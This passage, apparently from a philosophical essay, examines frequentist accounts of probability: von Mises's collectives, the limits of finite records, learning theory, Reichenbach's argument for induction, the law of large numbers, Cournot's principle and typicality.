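Tadaki (2016), in *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness*, reports Martin-Löf's view that these sequences are precisely the collectives von Mises wanted to define. A good reason to doubt this is that we must already know the probability of each finite opening to set up a test, whereas von Mises wanted to use sequences to define probabilities. Martin-Löf's definition identifies the sequences that suit a given probability, but it does not define probability itself. Tadaki's own proposal also starts with probabilities, keeping Kolmogorov's and adding random sequences to connect them with experiments.

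### What Ville's result refutes

Most mathematicians considered Ville's theorem fatal to von Mises's theory. Maurice Fréchet had already included Ville's construction in a survey of objections to the theory at a 1937 conference in Geneva. Von Mises replied that he accepted the theorem but did not consider it an objection.

*Roots of Randomness* largely sides with von Mises. Fréchet objected that a real coin's relative frequency would never stay on one side of its limit forever. But nobody observes a coin's limit, and von Mises used infinite sequences only as an idealisation for dealing with finite ones. He also did not accept that an event of probability zero cannot happen. In a collective, an outcome can occur infinitely often and still have a limiting frequency of 0, because it may become ever rarer.

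A second complaint was that collectives need not obey the law of the iterated logarithm. For endless tosses of a fair coin, this theorem implies that, with probability 1, the number of heads in the first n tosses infinitely often exceeds n/2 by nearly √(½ n log log n), and infinitely often falls short of it by nearly as much. Since collectives obey the law of large numbers, one can ask whether they should obey this law too. *Roots of Randomness* answers that von Mises never derived his limits from the law of large numbers. He assumed them because observed frequencies settle down, so he does not have to require that collectives satisfy a further theorem about "almost all" sequences. Someone who thinks of probability as a physical tendency, and of the limit as its usual effect, would have to require it.

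This defence works for the probability calculus, since every calculation about finite series of tosses still holds, including a version of the law of the iterated logarithm for finite series. It does less to support von Mises's reason for his second axiom. *Roots of Randomness* admits that Ville was right about gambling strategies but calls the point "not very serious", since the axioms only have to yield the laws of probability. Yet von Mises had presented the axiom as the principle that gambling systems fail, and a gambler with one dollar and no credit can get rich from some of his collectives. The axiom is therefore weaker than the experience of failed gambling systems that was supposed to justify it.

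### How much of Kolmogorov's theory follows

Limiting frequencies satisfy Kolmogorov's three basic axioms, as finite frequencies do, so the axioms are theorems about collectives, at least for attributes simple enough to have limiting frequencies.

The formula for conditional probability, P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B), can also be derived from collectives. Khrennikov (2014), in *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)*, notes that Kolmogorov had to adopt it as a definition. In a collective, we discard every trial on which B did not occur and count how often A occurs among the rest. If B occurred in 300 of 1,000 trials, and A and B occurred together in 120, the frequency of A among the remaining trials is 120/300, which equals 0.12/0.3. The same division holds in the limit whenever P(B) is above zero. The longer version of the second axiom ensures that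 the remaining trials also form a collective.

Countable additivity does not follow from von Mises's axioms, but he was willing to add it as a further axiom. He said that all of Kolmogorov's axioms could then form part of his own theory, though they could not replace its definition of probability. Without this axiom, theorems about an entire infinite sequence are true of Kolmogorov's measure but need not describe frequencies in any collective.

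Mathematicians chose Kolmogorov's system, which is much simpler to use, and hardly anyone now calculates with collectives. Kolmogorov gave von Mises more credit than most of them did, writing in 1963 that von Mises had established that applying the theory to real random phenomena must depend on some form of the frequency concept. But he also held that limits in infinite sequences do nothing to justify such applications, because the number of trials in practice is always finite.

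## Why a finite record never fixes the limit

A short proof supports Kolmogorov's doubt about limits. Whatever results a coin has given so far, later tosses can make the frequency of heads converge to any value from 0 to 1, or not converge at all. So if "the probability of heads is 1/2" means that the limiting frequency is 1/2, no finite series of tosses can prove or disprove it.

### The proof

Suppose a coin has landed heads 471 times in 1,000 tosses, and let r be any number from 0 to 1. We first construct an endless sequence of tosses whose limiting frequency of heads is r, by keeping the number of heads after m tosses equal to mr rounded down to a whole number. Each toss raises mr by at most 1, so the rounded number either stays the same, which makes the toss tails, or goes up by one, which makes it heads. The number of heads is always within 1 of mr, so the frequency is within 1/m of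 r and has r as its limit.

Now attach this sequence to the end of the record. After n tosses in all, let q be the frequency of heads in the attached part alone. The total number of heads is 471 + q(n − 1,000), and dividing by n gives the overall frequency:

q + (471 − 1,000q)/n.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the second term lies between −1,000/n and 1,000/n, so the first 1,000 tosses can shift the frequency by at most 1,000/n. This bound is 0.001 after a million tosses. As n grows, the bound shrinks toward zero and q approaches r, so the overall frequency approaches r as well.

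The same record can therefore begin sequences with very different limits:

| Tosses in all | Frequency, if the limit is 0.9 | Frequency, if the limit is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4710 | 0.4710 |
| 2,000 | 0.6855 | 0.3355 |
| 10,000 | 0.8571 | 0.2271 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8996 | 0.2003 |

A record of L tosses can change the relative frequency after n tosses by at most L/n. This bound goes to zero as n grows, however long the record is, though a longer record can take more tosses to become negligible.

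The record does not even establish that a limit exists. Suppose the first 1,000 tosses are followed by alternating blocks of heads and tails, each block twice as long as the one before. The relative frequency of heads then keeps swinging forever, and the first 1,000 tosses soon have no noticeable effect on the swings. A frequency that has swung widely for a million tosses may also converge afterward.

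A finite record still doesn't fix the limit if the sequence must also be disordered, as von Mises required. We can choose the attached sequence to be random in Church's sense, with limit r. Any computable place selection keeps at most 1,000 tosses from the record, then acts on the attached sequence like any other computable selection, since a program can store the 1,000 outcomes it has already read. The frequency of heads among the tosses it keeps still has the limit r, so the whole sequence is a collective in which heads has probability r.

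This shows only that a finite record is logically compatible with any limit. After seeing 471 heads in 1,000 tosses, most people would call a limit of 0.9 wildly improbable. But that is itself a judgment of probability, and whether a frequentist is entitled to make it depends on what the law of large numbers can establish.

### The missing toss number

The relative frequency converges to a limit if, for every tolerance ε, there is a toss number N such that the frequency is within ε of the limit at every toss after N.

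If the first two of these are fixed, the last becomes a claim such as "at every toss after the 500th, the frequency is within 0.01 of 1/2." Observation can refute this claim, and the 471 heads in 1,000 tosses do, because 0.471 is 0.029 below 1/2. But observation could never have verified it, since a later frequency might always have fallen outside that range.

The claim that there is some N after which the frequency stays within 0.01 of 1/2 is much safer. Someone who makes it can reply to the 471 heads that N is greater than 1,000. If the frequency is still 0.471 after a million tosses, N may be greater than a million. No finite record refutes the claim, because it does not specify N, and no finite record verifies it, because the frequency might still leave the permitted range later. The full definition requires such an N for every tolerance, however small.

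Watching the coin does not reveal N. Toss N may have happened long ago, but nothing in the record would show that it had.

Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, give a general account of such claims. They treat a hypothesis as the set of endless series of observations on which it would be true. They assume that every swan is eventually observed, so "All swans are white" is certain to be refuted if it is false. But physicists may find a new particle every year for a century and then never find another, so no finite series of discoveries can refute "There are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle" or its denial. By the proof above, the same is true of "the limiting frequency of heads is 1/2", which no finite series of tosses can refute or establish.

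This is awkward for anyone who accepts Karl Popper's criterion that a hypothesis is scientific only if some possible observation would falsify it. The hypothetical frequentist's probability statements all fail that test, except any that the set-up makes trivially true or false. One might conclude that the statements are not scientific, or that Popper's criterion is too strict. The particle example supports the second conclusion, since the number of particles seems a legitimate subject for physics.

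### How far from verifiable?

Mathematicians use the Borel hierarchy to grade hypotheses by how hard they are to settle. It classifies sets of sequences by how many layers of infinite combination it takes to build them.

The first level of the hierarchy contains the open sets, which correspond to verifiable hypotheses, and the closed sets, which correspond to refutable ones. The second level adds hypotheses of the form "at least one of these refutable claims is true", where the list of claims may be infinite, and their denials. A third-level hypothesis may be that every claim in an infinite list of these second-level claims is true.

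The three quantifiers in the definition of a limit match these levels. For fixed ε and N, the claim that the relative frequency stays within ε of 1/2 from trial N onward is refutable, so it belongs to the first level. "There is some N" joins infinitely many of these claims with "or", which gives a claim at the second level. "For every ε" joins infinitely many second-level claims with "and" (the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough), so the claim that the limit is 1/2 belongs to the third.

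Becher, Heiber and Slaman (2013) prove in *Normal Numbers and the Borel Hierarchy* that a closely related property, normality, cannot be defined with fewer layers. A number is normal in base 2 if, in its binary expansion, 0 and 1 each have limiting frequency 1/2, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have 1/4, and so on for longer blocks. Ki and Linton had already shown that the numbers normal in any one base form a set that is "complete" for the third level, meaning that every other set at that level reduces to it. Becher and colleagues gave a new proof and extended the result to numbers that are normal in all bases at once. If a simpler definition put these numbers at the second level, every set at the third level would also belong to the second, which is false.

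The grading determines what an investigator can hope for. Formal learning theory studies methods that are sure to reach the right answer eventually, even if nobody can tell when they have reached it. It grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, and the philosopher Kevin Kelly has done much to develop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* borrows William James's phrase "no bell tolls" to describe the moment of success. For example, someone who believes that all ravens are black until a non-black one appears will end up with the right belief whether or not all ravens are black. If they are all black, her belief is right from the start, but she is never certain of it.

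In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) say that a method verifies a hypothesis in the limit if its output settles permanently on the hypothesis when it is true and never settles on it when it is false. They report that, for endless series of tosses, this is possible exactly when the hypothesis is an infinite "or" of refutable claims. So the second level is reachable, but the third in general is not, and we can see why directly for a limiting frequency of 1/2.

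Suppose a method is supposed to verify in the limit that heads has limiting frequency 1/2. Give it tosses whose frequency of heads converges to 0.6. Because 0.6 is the wrong limit, the method must eventually output something other than "1/2". Once it has, and the frequency is close to 0.6, switch to tosses that bring the frequency toward 0.55, and wait for another output other than "1/2". Then switch to 0.525, and continue in the same way, halving the distance from 1/2 each time. The frequency in the resulting sequence converges to 1/2, but the method's output differs from "1/2" infinitely many times, so it never settles on the correct answer.

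Each sequence in this construction has a limit, so the method would fail even if we knew beforehand that a limit existed. That knowledge does help with easier questions. If we know the limit is either 0.4 or 0.6, we can name whichever is nearer to the current frequency, and from some toss onward the answer will always be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Both hypotheses allow any finite number of exceptions, so no finite record can refute either one, but a rule that changes its answer when more than 70% of the swans so far are of the other colour will eventually settle on the right answer.

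Kelly's approach therefore shows that an observer who keeps collecting evidence will eventually reach the right answer to some questions about limiting frequencies. But she must assume that a limit exists, which no tosses can show, and she never learns whether she has reached the answer yet. Genin and Kelly also allow methods a small chance of error. This makes many more hypotheses verifiable, but the chance of error is itself a probability, so its meaning is also in question.

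### Is velocity any better off?

A frequentist may protest that physics is full of limits. The velocity of a car at noon is the limit of its average velocities over shorter and shorter intervals:

v = lim [x(t + h) − x(t)]/h as h goes to 0,

where x(t) is the car's position at time t. Nobody ever takes more than finitely many readings of a car's position. For any finite set of readings there is a smooth path that fits them all and has whatever velocity at noon we choose. If that does not make velocity a disreputable quantity, it is hard to see why the same fact about coins should discredit limiting frequencies.

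This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the compatibility proof alone refutes frequentism, but Hájek thinks the comparison fails. The car has a position at every moment around noon, so all the average velocities in the definition are facts about its actual journey, and together they determine the limit whether or not anyone measures them. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and then melts it down, the actual tosses are consistent with any limit, so the frequentist has to appeal to tosses that never take place.

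This is why Hájek charges hypothetical frequentists with abandoning empiricism. Much of the appeal of frequencies was that people can observe them, unlike tendencies or degrees of rational belief. Finite frequentists identified probabilities with frequencies that people can count, but hypothetical frequentists identify them with frequencies in an endless hypothetical sequence, which no one can observe. The charge seems to me fair against anyone who became a frequentist for empiricist reasons. It has less force against someone who only wants to say what probabilities are and does not mind if they are hard to detect, though that person has lost one of the main arguments for choosing frequencies.

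The comparison with velocity also fails because a finite number of readings can narrow down a velocity, given a bound on how quickly it can change. Engineers know roughly how hard a car can accelerate. If its acceleration never exceeds 5 metres per second squared, its average velocity between two exact position readings a hundredth of a second apart is within 0.025 metres per second of its velocity at the first reading. The two readings therefore rule out most values of that velocity.

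### Sequences with a known rate of convergence

A frequentist could copy the engineers and admit only sequences that converge at a known rate. For example, we might require that after n tosses the frequency is never further than 1/√n from its limit. After 1,000 tosses the permitted distance is about 0.032, so a record of 471 heads would put the limit between about 0.439 and 0.503, a range that includes 1/2 but excludes 0.6. After a million tosses the permitted distance would be 0.001.

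Adding a rate of convergence moves the hypothesis "the limit is 1/2" from the third level of the Borel hierarchy to the first. The rate specifies, for each tolerance, a toss N after which the frequency must stay within that tolerance of 1/2, so N is no longer unknown. If the hypothesis with this rate is false, some finite record will refute it.

But the frequentist now has to know the rate. Tosses can show that a rate is wrong. If the frequency were 0.471 after 1,000 tosses and 0.52 after 10,000, the second figure would require a limit between 0.51 and 0.53, which does not overlap with the range from the first, so no limit would satisfy the rule. But they can't confirm a rate, because a sequence that has kept to it so far may break it later, so the claim about the rate is unverifiable too, like the claim about the limit that it replaced.

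The rule also gives wrong results for coins. After five heads in a row, the frequency differs from 1/2 by 0.5, which is more than 1/√5, or about 0.447. Five heads at the start would therefore prove that the probability of heads was not 1/2, although a fair coin begins that way once in 32 times. More tosses would not help, because by the law of the iterated logarithm an endless series of fair tosses breaks this rule infinitely often, with probability 1.

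A slower rate only delays the problem. If the permitted distance after n tosses is 1 divided by the cube root of n, it takes nine heads in a row to rule out a limit of 1/2. But any rate strict enough for some record to rule out a limit of 1/2 also implies that a fair coin cannot produce that record. We could require the frequency to stay within the permitted distance only from some toss N onward, but then N would again be unknown.

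A fixed rate of convergence also removes one advantage of infinite sequences, which is that they allow a fair coin to land heads 1,000 times in a row.

### Reichenbach's wager

Reichenbach tried to justify using the observed frequency without claiming to know the limit. He started from the requirement that probabilities be testable. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book on the theory of knowledge, he considered the probability of 5/6 that a die will show more than 1. A single throw of 1 does not refute this figure, since a probability of 5/6 leaves room for a 1, and a single throw of 4 does not confirm it, since the same could have happened if the probability were 1/6. He concluded that a probability statement about a single throw violates an elementary principle of empiricism, and that we should understand it as a statement about a frequency, which repeated throws can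 check.

His complaint applies to repeated throws as well. If the probability is a limit, 1,000 throws can neither prove nor refute a value of 5/6, whether 833 of them land above 1 or none do. A long series therefore has no logical advantage over a single throw, but it is part of a process that approaches the limit, if there is one. Reichenbach based his defence of induction on that process.

His rule is to take the frequency in the tosses so far as the estimate of the limit, and to revise it as more tosses come in. After 471 heads in 1,000 tosses, we estimate 0.471. He argued that we have nothing to lose by following this rule, not that the estimate is true or even probably close. If the limit exists, then by definition, for any tolerance there is some toss after which all our estimates are within that tolerance of the limit. If there is no limit, no other rule will find one either.

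Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, describes this as applying the idea of success in the limit to estimating probabilities. It is as strong as the case for the bold ornithologist. A sceptic who refuses to estimate anything without proof will never be wrong about a coin, but she will never have an estimate of the limit.

The argument gives a reason to prefer Reichenbach's rule to making no estimate, but no reason to prefer it to its many competitors. One competitor adds 300/n to the observed frequency after n tosses (and gives 1 if the sum would exceed 1). After our 1,000 tosses it gives 0.471 + 0.3 = 0.771. After 10,000 tosses the addition is 0.03, and after a million it is 0.0003. If the limit exists, this rule's estimates also converge to it. They may do so more slowly or more quickly than Reichenbach's, depending on how the coin lands.

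Other numbers work as well as 300. For any number x between 0 and 1, a rule can add 1,000(x − 0.471)/n to the observed frequency, again keeping the result between 0 and 1. That rule gives exactly x after 1,000 tosses and still converges to the limit. So the choice of rule is as open as the compatibility proof showed the coin's future to be, since for every possible estimate there is a rule that gives it now and that Reichenbach's argument justifies equally well.

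Reichenbach knew about such rules and thought that we could choose among them by simplicity, which favors the rule that adds nothing. That rule is easier to calculate, but this doesn't give him the reason he needed to rely on 0.471 rather than 0.771 when deciding how to bet today.

Learning theorists face a general form of this objection in Wesley Salmon's complaint, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that convergence in the long run is consistent with any crazy behaviour in the short run. They respond by adding a second aim, such as changing one's mind as few times as possible. In the raven example, someone who says "all ravens are black" after seeing only black ones will change her mind at most once, but someone who predicts a non-black raven may have to drop that prediction after seeing enough black ravens and then return to it when a white one appears. So if we care about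 stable beliefs as well as true ones, we have a reason to generalise now.

That answer does not carry over to coins. Even if we know that the limit is either 0.4 or 0.6, the tosses can look as if they are heading for 0.4 until any given reliable method answers 0.4, then for 0.6 until it answers 0.6, and so on as many times as we like before the relative frequency settles down. Any reliable method may therefore have to change its answer any number of times, so the worst case is the same for sensible methods and silly ones. The ravens were easier because a single non-black raven settles the question for good, and no single toss does that for a limit.

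Kelly writes in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* that Reichenbach's argument has almost no philosophical following today, though learning theory grew out of it. *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction* attributes part of this neglect to his frequency interpretation of probability, which had become unpopular as more people came to treat probabilities as degrees of belief. But the objection from rival rules does not depend on that interpretation. It applies to anyone whose only reason for an estimate of a limit is that the method used converges.

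### Kolmogorov's remark

The compatibility proof also shows that a known limit places no constraint on a finite record. Suppose a casino knew for certain that a coin's limiting frequency of heads was 1/2. It could deduce nothing about the next 1,000 tosses, or the next billion, because any finite series of results can begin a sequence with limit 1/2. Yet casinos, insurers and physicists only ever deal with finite series.

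Kolmogorov's 1963 remark was about applications of this kind. Muchnik and Semenov (2003), in *On the Role of the Law of Large Numbers*, quote him as having long held that the concept of limiting frequency "does not contribute anything" to justifying the use of probability theory in practice. He had also believed that pure mathematics could not rigorously treat frequencies in a large but finite number of trials. He gave up only this second opinion. Vovk and Shafer (2003), in *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability*, report that he never changed his mind about limits, although Muchnik and Semenov add that he valued research on infinite sequences as a source of ideas.

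He changed his second opinion because he came to think that there cannot be many simple rules for selecting trials. This let him define a finite counterpart of von Mises's collectives, a sequence of fixed length in which the frequency stays nearly the same in every sufficiently long selection made by a simple rule. His definition specifies a tolerance and a minimum length, so one can check a finished record against it for any given list of rules.

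## Whether the law of large numbers closes the gap

People who dismiss a limiting frequency of 0.9 after 471 heads in 1,000 tosses usually rely on the law of large numbers. If the tosses are independent and each has probability p of landing heads, then in a long series the relative frequency of heads is probably close to p. Jacob Bernoulli's proof of this appeared in 1713. One could try to turn the theorem into a definition by saying that the probability of heads is the number the frequency probably approaches.

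### The weak law

The weak law of large numbers concerns one number of tosses at a time. If rₙ is the relative frequency of heads in the first n tosses, then for every tolerance ε > 0

P(|rₙ − p| ≥ ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

The shortest proof goes through Chebyshev's inequality. Score each head as 1 and each tail as 0, so that rₙ is the average score. A single score misses p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. Its squared error is therefore on average

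p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

To get the squared error of rₙ, we add up the n errors, square the sum and divide by n². Squaring also produces products of errors on different tosses, but these average zero because the tosses are independent. That leaves an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n.

Now let q be the probability that rₙ misses p by ε or more. Every such miss has a squared error of at least ε², so the misses alone contribute at least qε² to the average. Hence

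q ≤ p(1 − p)/(nε²) ≤ 1/(4nε²),

since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. The bound goes to zero as n grows, which proves the law.

The proof also gives a sufficient number of tosses. For a tolerance of 0.01, Chebyshev's bound falls to 5% at 50,000 tosses. Hoeffding's inequality,

q ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

does better. Setting ε = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln 40/0.0002, or about 18,444.4. So 18,445 independent tosses put the frequency within 0.01 of p with probability at least 0.95, whatever p is.

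For a fair coin about 9,600 tosses would do, because Hoeffding's bound is generous. Spanos (2013), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, warns that such bounds can lead an inference astray. For 100 tosses of a fair coin and a tolerance of 0.1, Hoeffding's bound is 0.271, against which he sets a value of 0.0455. (That value comes from the normal curve. Counting the actual outcomes gives about 0.057.)

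### The strong law

The strong law concerns the whole endless series:

P(lim rₙ = p) = 1.

Émile Borel stated the strong law of large numbers for coin tossing in 1909 and, according to Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006), "more or less proved" it.

The weak law alone doesn't rule out a single series that keeps straying from p, though ever more rarely. Suppose a faulty alarm rings on night n with probability 1/n, independently of other nights. On any given night in the distant future, it will almost certainly be silent. But because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, the alarm rings infinitely often with probability 1.

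For coin tosses, however, Hoeffding's bounds shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. For a tolerance of 0.01, the bounds for toss 61,031 and all later tosses add up to less than 0.05. So with probability at least 0.95, the frequency stays within 0.01 of p from toss 61,031 onward. For any tolerance, we can make the sum as small as we like by starting late enough, so the strong law follows.

This calculation supplies the very toss number N that no finite record can reveal. But it supplies it only with a probability attached.

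### Where the probabilities go in

The assumptions of both laws, like their conclusions, are about probabilities. Independence means that the probability of heads on both of two tosses is the product of the separate probabilities. Without independence, the frequency can differ from the probability even in the long run. If a machine tosses a fair coin once and then copies the result forever, each result has probability 1/2 of being heads, but the frequency of heads is 0 or 1. Some versions of the law require less than full independence, but their weaker assumptions are still about probabilities.

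The tosses must also have the same p. If the probability of heads changes as the coin wears, the frequency follows the average of the changing values, which need not converge.

The theorem also doesn't determine p. If we assume a fair coin, the sequences in which the frequency of heads converges to 1/2 have probability 1, and those in which it converges to 2/3 have probability 0. If we assume a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3, these two probabilities are swapped, although the possible sequences are the same.

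Finally, the conclusion contains a probability, whether it is the 0.95 of the finite version or the 1 of Borel's.

### The circle and the regress

If we define a coin's probability of heads, p, as the number that its frequency of heads will probably come close to, the definition is circular, because "probably" already relies on the idea of probability. Spanos quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who objected in 1965 that a frequency can always differ from p by more than the tolerance, that this is "merely rather unlikely", and that "unlikely" is itself a probability idea.

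A frequentist may try to interpret that last probability as a frequency too. "With probability at least 0.95" would then mean that if we made many series of 18,445 tosses, at least 95% of them would have a frequency within 0.01 of p. But in an actual collection of series, the proportion might be 93%, or 60%. We can prove only that it is probably not far below 95%. To get this proportion within 0.01 of the probability that a single series succeeds, again with probability 0.95, we need 18,445 series, or about 340 million tosses. Interpreting the new 0.95 as a frequency takes 18,445 such collections, or about 6.3 trillion tosses, and the result is still only probable.

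Von Mises can stop the regress in a limited sense. If we divide one of his collectives into blocks of 18,445 tosses, his axioms imply that the proportion of blocks whose relative frequency is within 0.01 of p has a limit of at least 0.95. The 0.95 then refers to a limiting frequency. His definition is not circular either, since he never used the law of large numbers to define p. But that limit places no constraint on any finite number of blocks, including the one block that somebody has actually tossed, so his theorem no longer connects p with a finite record.

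Von Mises also cannot use the strong law to explain why the frequency has a limit at all, a question Pruss (2009) raises in *Frequentism*. Someone with an independent account of chance can give that explanation. For von Mises there is no probability unless the limit already exists, so he cannot use the probability to explain the limit.

The probabilist Alfréd Rényi argued that there is no vicious circle, because Bernoulli's law is a theorem deduced from the mathematical concept of probability. Spanos agrees, and they are clearly right about the theorem, since neither law presupposes that probabilities are frequencies. But this defence works by leaving P uninterpreted. If we cut an iron rod into 1,024 equal pieces and label each with a different one of the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses, about 66% of the iron will carry labels with four, five or six heads. If we do the same for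 much longer runs of tosses, nearly all the iron will carry labels with about half heads. This is the weak law with P interpreted as a share of the iron, and it gives us no reason to expect anything about how a coin will land.

### Why probability one is not certainty

The strong law's conclusion has probability 1, but exceptions are still possible. A fair coin can produce HTTHTT…, in which the limiting frequency of heads is 1/3. Inserting two tails after every toss in any endless sequence gives a new sequence in which the frequency of heads can't have a limit above 1/3. Different original sequences give different new ones, so there are as many exceptions as there are sequences.

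The exceptions to the law together have probability zero, but so does each individual sequence, since its first n tosses have probability 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Any infinite series of tosses therefore produces a sequence that had probability zero. For this reason, Kolmogorov refused to infer impossibility from zero probability. In his view, we may conclude only that the event is practically impossible on one particular trial, and it may still occur in a long enough series of trials.

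### Confidence intervals

Frequentist statisticians can use the finite version of the law without knowing p, because the frequency is within 0.01 of p exactly when p is within 0.01 of the frequency. A statistician who always makes 18,445 tosses and reports the interval rₙ ± 0.01 has a probability of at least 0.95 of reporting an interval that contains p. Such an interval is called a 95% confidence interval.

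With 1,000 tosses, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of about 0.043, so 471 heads give an interval from 0.428 to 0.514. Spanos uses the more common margin c√(rₙ(1 − rₙ)/n), where c is about 1.96 for 95%, which gives a narrower interval from 0.440 to 0.502. The 95% for this interval is only approximate. If 1,000 tosses produced no heads, this margin would be zero, and the interval would exclude a coin with a 1 in 10,000 probability of heads.

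If statisticians ran many such series of tosses, about 95% or more of their intervals would contain the right value, even if every series used a different coin. The 95% is therefore a frequency that describes the method, like the 3% in the tea-tasting test, and not the probability that p lies between 0.428 and 0.514.

This is a better argument for estimating p by the observed frequency than Reichenbach's, which relied only on convergence. The rival rule that adds 300/n to the frequency also converges. After 1,000 tosses, an interval of 0.043 either side of the observed frequency has a probability of at least 95% of containing p, whatever p is. If the coin is fair, the same interval around the rival's estimate has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁵⁰ of containing 1/2.

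Reichenbach could not have used this argument in his defence of induction, since it assumes that the tosses are independent and have a constant probability. The argument also does not escape the regress, because fewer than 900 of the intervals from 1,000 actual series might contain the true value, and the statistician can say only that this is extremely improbable.

### Cournot's principle

Spanos tries to connect the theorem with actual data by assuming that the data are a "truly typical" product of the model and then testing that assumption. One such test counts unbroken runs of the same outcome. A fair coin averages about 500 runs in 1,000 tosses, but HTHTHT… has 1,000, so a statistician who saw that sequence would reject the model. Spanos holds that such tests rely solely on combinatorics. Combinatorics shows that very few sequences have so many runs, but not that we should expect to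 get one of the others.

Bernoulli had proposed filling this gap by treating an event of very high probability as "morally certain". The naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at 9,999 in 10,000. In 1843 the mathematician and philosopher Antoine-Augustin Cournot went further, arguing that probability theory has empirical meaning only because we declare events of vanishingly small probability physically impossible. He compared them to a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. Later writers gave the name Cournot's principle to the rule that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen.

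Borel regarded a probability of 10⁻⁶ as negligible on the human scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ as negligible on the cosmic scale. By Hoeffding's inequality, 72,544 tosses are enough to bring the probability that the frequency differs from p by 0.01 or more below the human threshold, and 579,113 are enough to bring it below the cosmic one. Someone who accepts the principle that events of negligible probability will not happen can then predict that the frequency in this finite series will be within 0.01 of p, without adding a "probably" that needs interpreting.

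The principle can do this only if it applies to a single case. Shafer and Vovk distinguish this form from a weaker one, that improbable events happen only rarely in repeated trials. Because "rarely" refers to frequency, the weaker form implies only that frequencies usually approximate probabilities. Anyone who estimates p from one series must still assume that the frequency in that series is close to p.

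The words "in advance" matter just as much. Any particular result of 20 tosses has a probability of 1/1,048,576, which is below Borel's human threshold, and one of them must occur, so noticing afterwards that the result was improbable does not refute the principle. Specifying an event in advance is not quite enough, though, because someone could write down all 1,048,576 results beforehand, apply the principle to each, and conclude that the coin will not produce any of them. Kolmogorov remarked that from the practical certainty of each of a very large number of claims we can draw no conclusion about all of them together. Defenders of the principle therefore have to limit how many events a person may single out, and it is hard to see how they could state the limit exactly.

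German critics rejected the idea. The textbook author Emanuel Czuber insisted that an event can happen however small its probability. Johannes von Kries, a philosopher of probability, accepted Bernoulli's theorem but thought it showed only that a large deviation is as unlikely as, say, some very long run of heads, not what will actually happen. Shafer and Vovk think this disagreement can be seen as a quibble about words, since both sides proceed as if the deviation will not occur.

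In practice that is right, but the difference matters to a definition. The principle is literally false for events that have enough opportunities to occur. It is very sensible as advice to disregard improbable events, but then it gives probability a meaning through what we should expect. Neither reading makes a probability a frequency. Paul Lévy, who thought the principle was the only connection between the theory and reality, compared an objective probability to a length or a weight, a physical constant that we measure by a frequency. A frequentist who adopts the principle can connect finite records with probabilities, but has to treat the two as different things.

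In *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a more cautious rule, that a hypothesis is unwarranted if the data are sufficiently atypical of it. They accept that data can't logically contradict a statistical theory. They also note that, strictly, all data may be atypical, because every exact result has probability zero under a continuous distribution. A statistician therefore has to choose which features of the data to test, much as Cournot's followers have to choose their events.

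### Typical frequencies

Another way to avoid the circularity is to replace the second "probably" with "typically". A property is typical of a set if nearly all the set's members have it, according to some measure of size. Physicists use this idea to explain why ice melts in a warm room. Nearly all the microscopic arrangements that an ice cube might be in lead to a puddle.

Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, applies this to coins. In a deterministic world, the initial state x of the universe settles how every toss will land. Let r_N(x) be the frequency of heads in the first N tosses of a universe that starts in state x, and let λ measure the size of sets of initial states. Heads has probability p, on his definition, if the tosses are repeatable without end in principle, are uncorrelated, and for every ε > 0

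lim λ(|r_N(x) − p| < ε) = 1 as N → ∞.

This is the weak law with λ in place of P. A finite series then typically has a frequency close to p. Hubert cites the 10,000 tosses that John Kerrich reported in 1946, with 5,067 heads, as the kind of regularity he wants to explain.

Hubert's definition of probability refers to nearly all universes, so a fair coin's probability of heads is 1/2 even in the few universes where it lands heads 95% of the time. He can therefore say, as von Mises could not, that a coin's limiting frequency differs from its probability. But many people became frequentists because they wanted the frequency in our own universe to determine the probability, and under Hubert's definition it doesn't. He accepts this drawback, and he leaves the probabilities of single events to other accounts.

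In *Typicality First*, Wilhelm argues that when the strong law is applied to physical systems, its outer P measures the size of a set of sequences, so the law means "probabilities typically equal frequencies". This is a more modest claim than defining p as a frequency, which he does not do. He regards his reading of P as the natural one because mathematicians designed measures to express sizes, and he thinks the same point holds for finite series.

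### Is "typical" another word for "probable"?

Hubert and Wilhelm both deny it. Hubert quotes the mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein, who holds that a measure of typicality serves only to identify sets small enough to ignore, so the difference between giving a set the value 1/2 and giving it 3/4 has no meaning. Wilhelm adds that sizes are not likelihoods, that the two support different explanations, and that typicality guides outright belief while probability guides degrees of belief.

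But we cannot calculate what is typical without the intermediate values. To show that nearly all sequences have a limit of 1/2, we must use a measure that gives size 1/2 to the sequences that begin with heads, 1/4 to those that begin with two heads, and so on. A measure that gives them sizes 2/3, 4/9, and so on makes a limit of 2/3 typical instead. Hubert's requirement that the tosses be uncorrelated has the same difficulty, since it compares such intermediate sizes. He could reply that this condition is only a tool for proving convergence and drop it from the definition, but he would still need a reason for choosing one measure over another.

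Wilhelm offers two arguments, the first from the mechanics of coin tossing. If we plot a coin's upward speed against its rate of spin, the regions that lead to heads and to tails alternate and have nearly equal areas. Almost any reasonable distribution of speeds and spins therefore gives heads a probability of about one half. The argument is good, but it covers only devices with dynamics of this kind, and it has to exclude distributions concentrated on the heads regions.

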